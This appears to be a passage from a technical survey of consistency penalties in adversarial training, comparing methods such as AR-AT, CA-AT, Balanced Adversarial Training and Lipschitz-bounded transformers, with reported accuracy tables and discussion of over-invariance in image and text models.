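Irpan and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients and so cancels almost any constant factor in the loss. A consistency term's weight therefore hardly matters when the term is the entire loss, and their weight of 0.0001 should matter mainly when ACT is combined with another loss. This fits their result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where ACT and BCT together did about as well as BCT alone.

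### When the gradients point in different directions

The gradients of two losses conflict when their dot product is negative, so a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. Waseda and colleagues looked for such conflict in image classifiers trained with all three terms of the template: a clean loss, an adversarial loss and a penalty on the distance between the hidden states z (clean) and z′ (perturbed). When gradients flowed through both z and z′, the penalty's gradient conflicted with that of the two classification losses for over 40% of parameters.

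The 40% figure suggests that the losses were mostly unrelated, since two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs about half the time. Splitting the penalty in two gives better evidence of conflict. One half pulls z′ towards a fixed z, and the other pulls z towards a fixed z′. The conflict was strong when Waseda and colleagues trained with only the half that moves z, but most of it disappeared when they used only the half that moves z′, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the clean side. In ResNet-18, a small image network, the average cosine similarity between the gradients rose from 0.06 to 0.68.

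But removing the conflict did not reliably improve accuracy. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and variance over a batch of images. Perturbed images have different statistics from clean ones, so averages over a mixture don't accurately describe either. To fix this, Waseda and colleagues used split normalisation, which keeps separate statistics for clean and perturbed images during training and uses only the perturbed-image statistics afterwards. The table gives percentage accuracy, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack. WideResNet is a larger network, and CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

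| Setting | Plain penalty | Stop-gradient | Split normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93 / 46.50 | 82.47 / 45.21 | 84.35 / 47.96 | 85.51 / 49.30 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.25 / 41.17 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 88.27 / 47.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 67.04 / 22.25 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 61.70 / 20.72 | 61.82 / 19.76 | 62.72 / 24.32 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

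Stop-gradient alone raised both clean accuracy and robustness in only two of the four settings, whereas split normalisation raised both in all four. Adding stop-gradient to split normalisation mostly helped accuracy on clean images, by 1 to 5 points, and changed robustness by −0.2 to +1.3 points.

The normalisation statistics had a large effect on accuracy. When Waseda and colleagues tested a trained ResNet-18 with the statistics for clean images, changing nothing else, clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

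The full AR-AT method adds a small network that predicts z from z′, which stabilizes training, and applies the penalty at several late layers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.3% and 48.5% for TRADES. On the larger WideResNet, it was 6.6 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images but a point less robust. The penalty's weight was not critical, since varying it from 10 to 120 changed accuracy under PGD by about 2 points on ResNet-18 and 3.5 on WideResNet.

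### Did the penalty bring the representations closer?

Waseda and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed hidden states just before the last layer of ResNet-18. It was 0.942 for adversarial training with no penalty and 0.945 for AR-AT, a small difference even though AR-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.6 points higher. TRADES, which penalises only outputs, gave 0.969. The plain penalty that lets both the clean and perturbed hidden states move gave the highest similarity, 0.9985, but its accuracy was worse than AR-AT's and its clean hidden states separated the classes less well.

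Ordinary adversarial training already brought the representations about as close together as AR-AT did, and the method that brought them closest was not the best. The comparison is limited because features in these networks are never negative, which tends to make any two of them look similar, and because the attack is different for each model. But it is one of the few that measure the gap with and without a penalty.

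### Balancing the losses automatically

AR-AT sets the weights of the clean and adversarial losses from the model's progress. If Acc is the model's accuracy on clean training images in the previous epoch, then

weight on the adversarial loss = Acc, weight on the clean loss = 1 − Acc

When the model classifies 60% of clean images correctly, the loss on perturbed images gets a weight of 0.6 and the loss on clean images gets 0.4. At 90% the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so training shifts towards perturbed images as clean accuracy improves. On ResNet-18, this rule gave 52.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 52.3% for the best of five fixed settings. On WideResNet, it gave 52.7%, 2.4 points above the best fixed setting, but lost about a point of clean accuracy. The rule does not set the weight of the consistency term, which someone still has to choose.

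Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training (CA-AT), in a paper of the same name, to handle conflict between the clean and adversarial losses by adjusting the gradients instead of the loss weights. They measure this conflict by combining the lengths of the two gradients with the angle between them, and prove that the measure has an upper limit that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. In a small model that tells handwritten ones from twos, where the worst perturbation has an exact formula, the measured conflict grew at nearly this rate.

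Write g_c for the gradient of the clean loss, g_a for that of the adversarial loss, and φ for their cosine similarity. CA-AT sets a threshold γ, such as 0.8. If φ is above γ, it updates the model with g_c alone. Otherwise it uses

g = g_a + k · g_c, with k = (|g_a| / |g_c|) · ( γ√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − γ²) ) / √(1 − γ²)

which adds just enough of g_c to bring the cosine similarity between g and g_c up to γ. For gradients of equal length and γ = 0.8, k is 0.47 when φ = 0.6, 1.33 when φ = 0 and 1.67 when φ = −0.6, so the clean loss gets more weight as the conflict grows. (The paper's text attaches this weight to the adversarial loss, but the update rule attaches it to the clean one.) The rule fails in the extreme case that Xue and colleagues use to motivate it. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, g is zero, just as it is when one averages two opposite gradients of equal length.

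The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are very large, but their size is doubtful. With ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD at the usual budget of 8/255 was 74.4% with CA-AT and 47.0% with equal weights. CA-AT's accuracy fell only to 70.3% when the budget quadrupled, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, cut CA-AT's accuracy to 63.0% at the usual budget and 44.6% at the largest. Xue and colleagues also ran the targeted form of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation. At the largest budget, it left CA-AT with lower accuracy (40.4%) than equal weights (45.1%).

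### What carries over to transformers

Language models normalise each token's vector using only the numbers in that vector, so clean and perturbed inputs never share statistics and split normalisation is unnecessary. Waseda and colleagues warn that their method may not apply directly to transformers, but its stop-gradient does not depend on the type of normalisation. Their closest comparison to a transformer is probably the one in which normalisation was already split, and there adding stop-gradient raised clean accuracy every time. CAPO and ACT already take their targets from a frozen model, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient.

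CA-AT's projection also works on any architecture. Xue and colleagues tested it on two image transformers, fine-tuning small add-on modules on photographs of birds and dogs. It balanced clean and robust accuracy better than fixed loss weights did, though the gain was smaller on one of the models. They also combined it with the TRADES loss and with logit pairing on CIFAR-10. This is the closest they came to resolving conflicts that involve a consistency term.

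Advice about which layers to target transfers less well. AR-AT worked best when it penalized only late layers. But when Irpan and colleagues let ACT update only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 60.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% when ACT could update every layer.

### Models that ignore too much

A consistency term rewards a model for treating two inputs alike, which is a mistake if the inputs mean different things. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies this failure using invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct one, these change the correct answer while the model's answer stays the same.

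If the correct label for a number is its sign, an input of 0.5 changes class after a shift of just over 0.5. A model that labels 0.5 correctly and keeps that label for every shift of up to 1 must wrongly label −0.4 positive. To avoid this, the perturbation budget would have to be smaller than the smallest change that alters the meaning, which differs between inputs. A better distance measure would solve the problem only if inputs with the same meaning were always closer together than inputs with different meanings. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task, since one could then classify any input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

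Researchers tested this on MNIST digits by editing images within the budget to make people read them as a different digit. One published model was mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of the test set correctly and to keep those answers under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel. The model agreed with human labellers on 63% of 100 images edited by an algorithm within that budget, and on 12% of 50 images edited by hand. The guarantee held, but keeping the same answer was the wrong goal for many of these images because people now read them as different digits.

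Models that were more resistant to ordinary attacks did worse on the edited images, and even training with budgets below 0.1 made models do worse on them than an undefended network. Ordinary test scores do not reveal this problem. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, although it has little to do with what makes an 8.

These models used adversarial or certified training, so over-invariance is not unique to consistency terms. Consistency terms are more prone to it, though, because they do not depend on the correct answer.

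Tramèr and colleagues found that also rotating and shifting the training images brought models closer to human judgement, but models trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one. They note that their result concerns only the final classification and implies nothing about the hidden layers. Other researchers had found the opposite effect in robust models, where it is harder to find two images of different classes with nearly the same logits. A penalty on hidden states might therefore behave differently from a penalty on answers.

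Another reply is to train on both perturbation-based and invariance-based examples. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' hand-edited digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave a better balance, with 79.0% under PGD and 71.0% on the edited digits, although the undefended model was still the best on edited digits. Training on one kind and then the other worked less well. Training with labels from the editing algorithm cut the standard model's accuracy on ordinary digits to 7.9%, but with labels from ten people it stayed at 95%. Each robustness figure is based on only about 100 images.

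### Over-invariance in text

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found the same trade-off in BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers attacked models by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the answer, and by replacing one word with its antonym, which usually should change it. For example, a BERT model judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates, and still did so with 97.6% confidence after the antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them.

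The table gives results for BERT on MNLI, in per cent. A lower attack success rate is better. SAFER trains on random synonym substitutions, while A2T trains on substitutions chosen by an attack.

| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

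SAFER was the most resistant to synonyms but the most vulnerable to antonyms, and its vulnerability to antonyms rose further with RoBERTa, from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T substantially reduced vulnerability to synonyms without increasing vulnerability to antonyms, so the trade-off is avoidable at moderate levels of robustness.

Chen and colleagues' own method, Balanced Adversarial Training, pairs a consistency term with its opposite. In its simpler form, with d for the distance between representations, the added loss is

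α · d(x, synonym version) + β · max(0, m − d(x, antonym version))

The α term pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the β term pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original. The version in the table uses a triplet loss, which does both in one term. It nearly halved the success of antonym attacks but lost more than half of SAFER's gain on synonyms. Some antonym swaps leave the right answer unchanged, so the antonym figures overstate the problem somewhat.

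Embedding perturbations are less prone to this problem as long as they are too small to change the nearest vocabulary word. CROW's budget is far larger than SMART's, so whether it meets this condition needs to be checked. Methods that add text carry more risk because the added text can be relevant, such as a user's correct suggestion. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that BCT and ACT might teach models to ignore too much. They saw only a small effect on instruction-following, but did not test for it exhaustively.

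### Limiting sensitivity in the weights

Training can also build a limit on sensitivity into the model. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that keeps the Lipschitz constant of the whole transformer below a known bound. This bound holds for every input and every perturbation, so training needs no attack, and gradient masking cannot make the bound look stronger than it is.

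The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value. After each training step, Newhouse and colleagues shrink any weight matrix whose largest singular value exceeds a set limit. They also change the architecture. They remove layer normalisation, rescale the dot products in attention, and replace the usual residual connection, x + block(x), with a weighted average over N layers:

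(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x)

If a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the usual residual connection can double a perturbation, so the bound after 12 such steps is 4,096. With the weighted average, the bound stays at 1. However, this works only while the weights and hidden states stay small, and the models needed larger ones to predict text well.

Tightly bounding how much a language model's output can change per unit of change in its input greatly reduced accuracy. A model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 39.4% of the time when trained without a bound. Accuracy was 21.2% with a bound of 10 and 36.5% with a bound of 10¹¹⁰. Matching the ordinary model took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A bound that large gives no practical protection, because it still allows a perturbation of a billionth to change the output by 10²⁵⁵.

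The true sensitivity may be far lower than the bound, since bounds that multiply across layers are loose. The largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160 over a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A small bound doesn't prove robustness either. Dividing all the output scores by 10 makes the bound ten times smaller without changing which token ranks first, so the bound is meaningful only relative to the gaps between scores.

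Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on a small image classifier, training two versions to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619.
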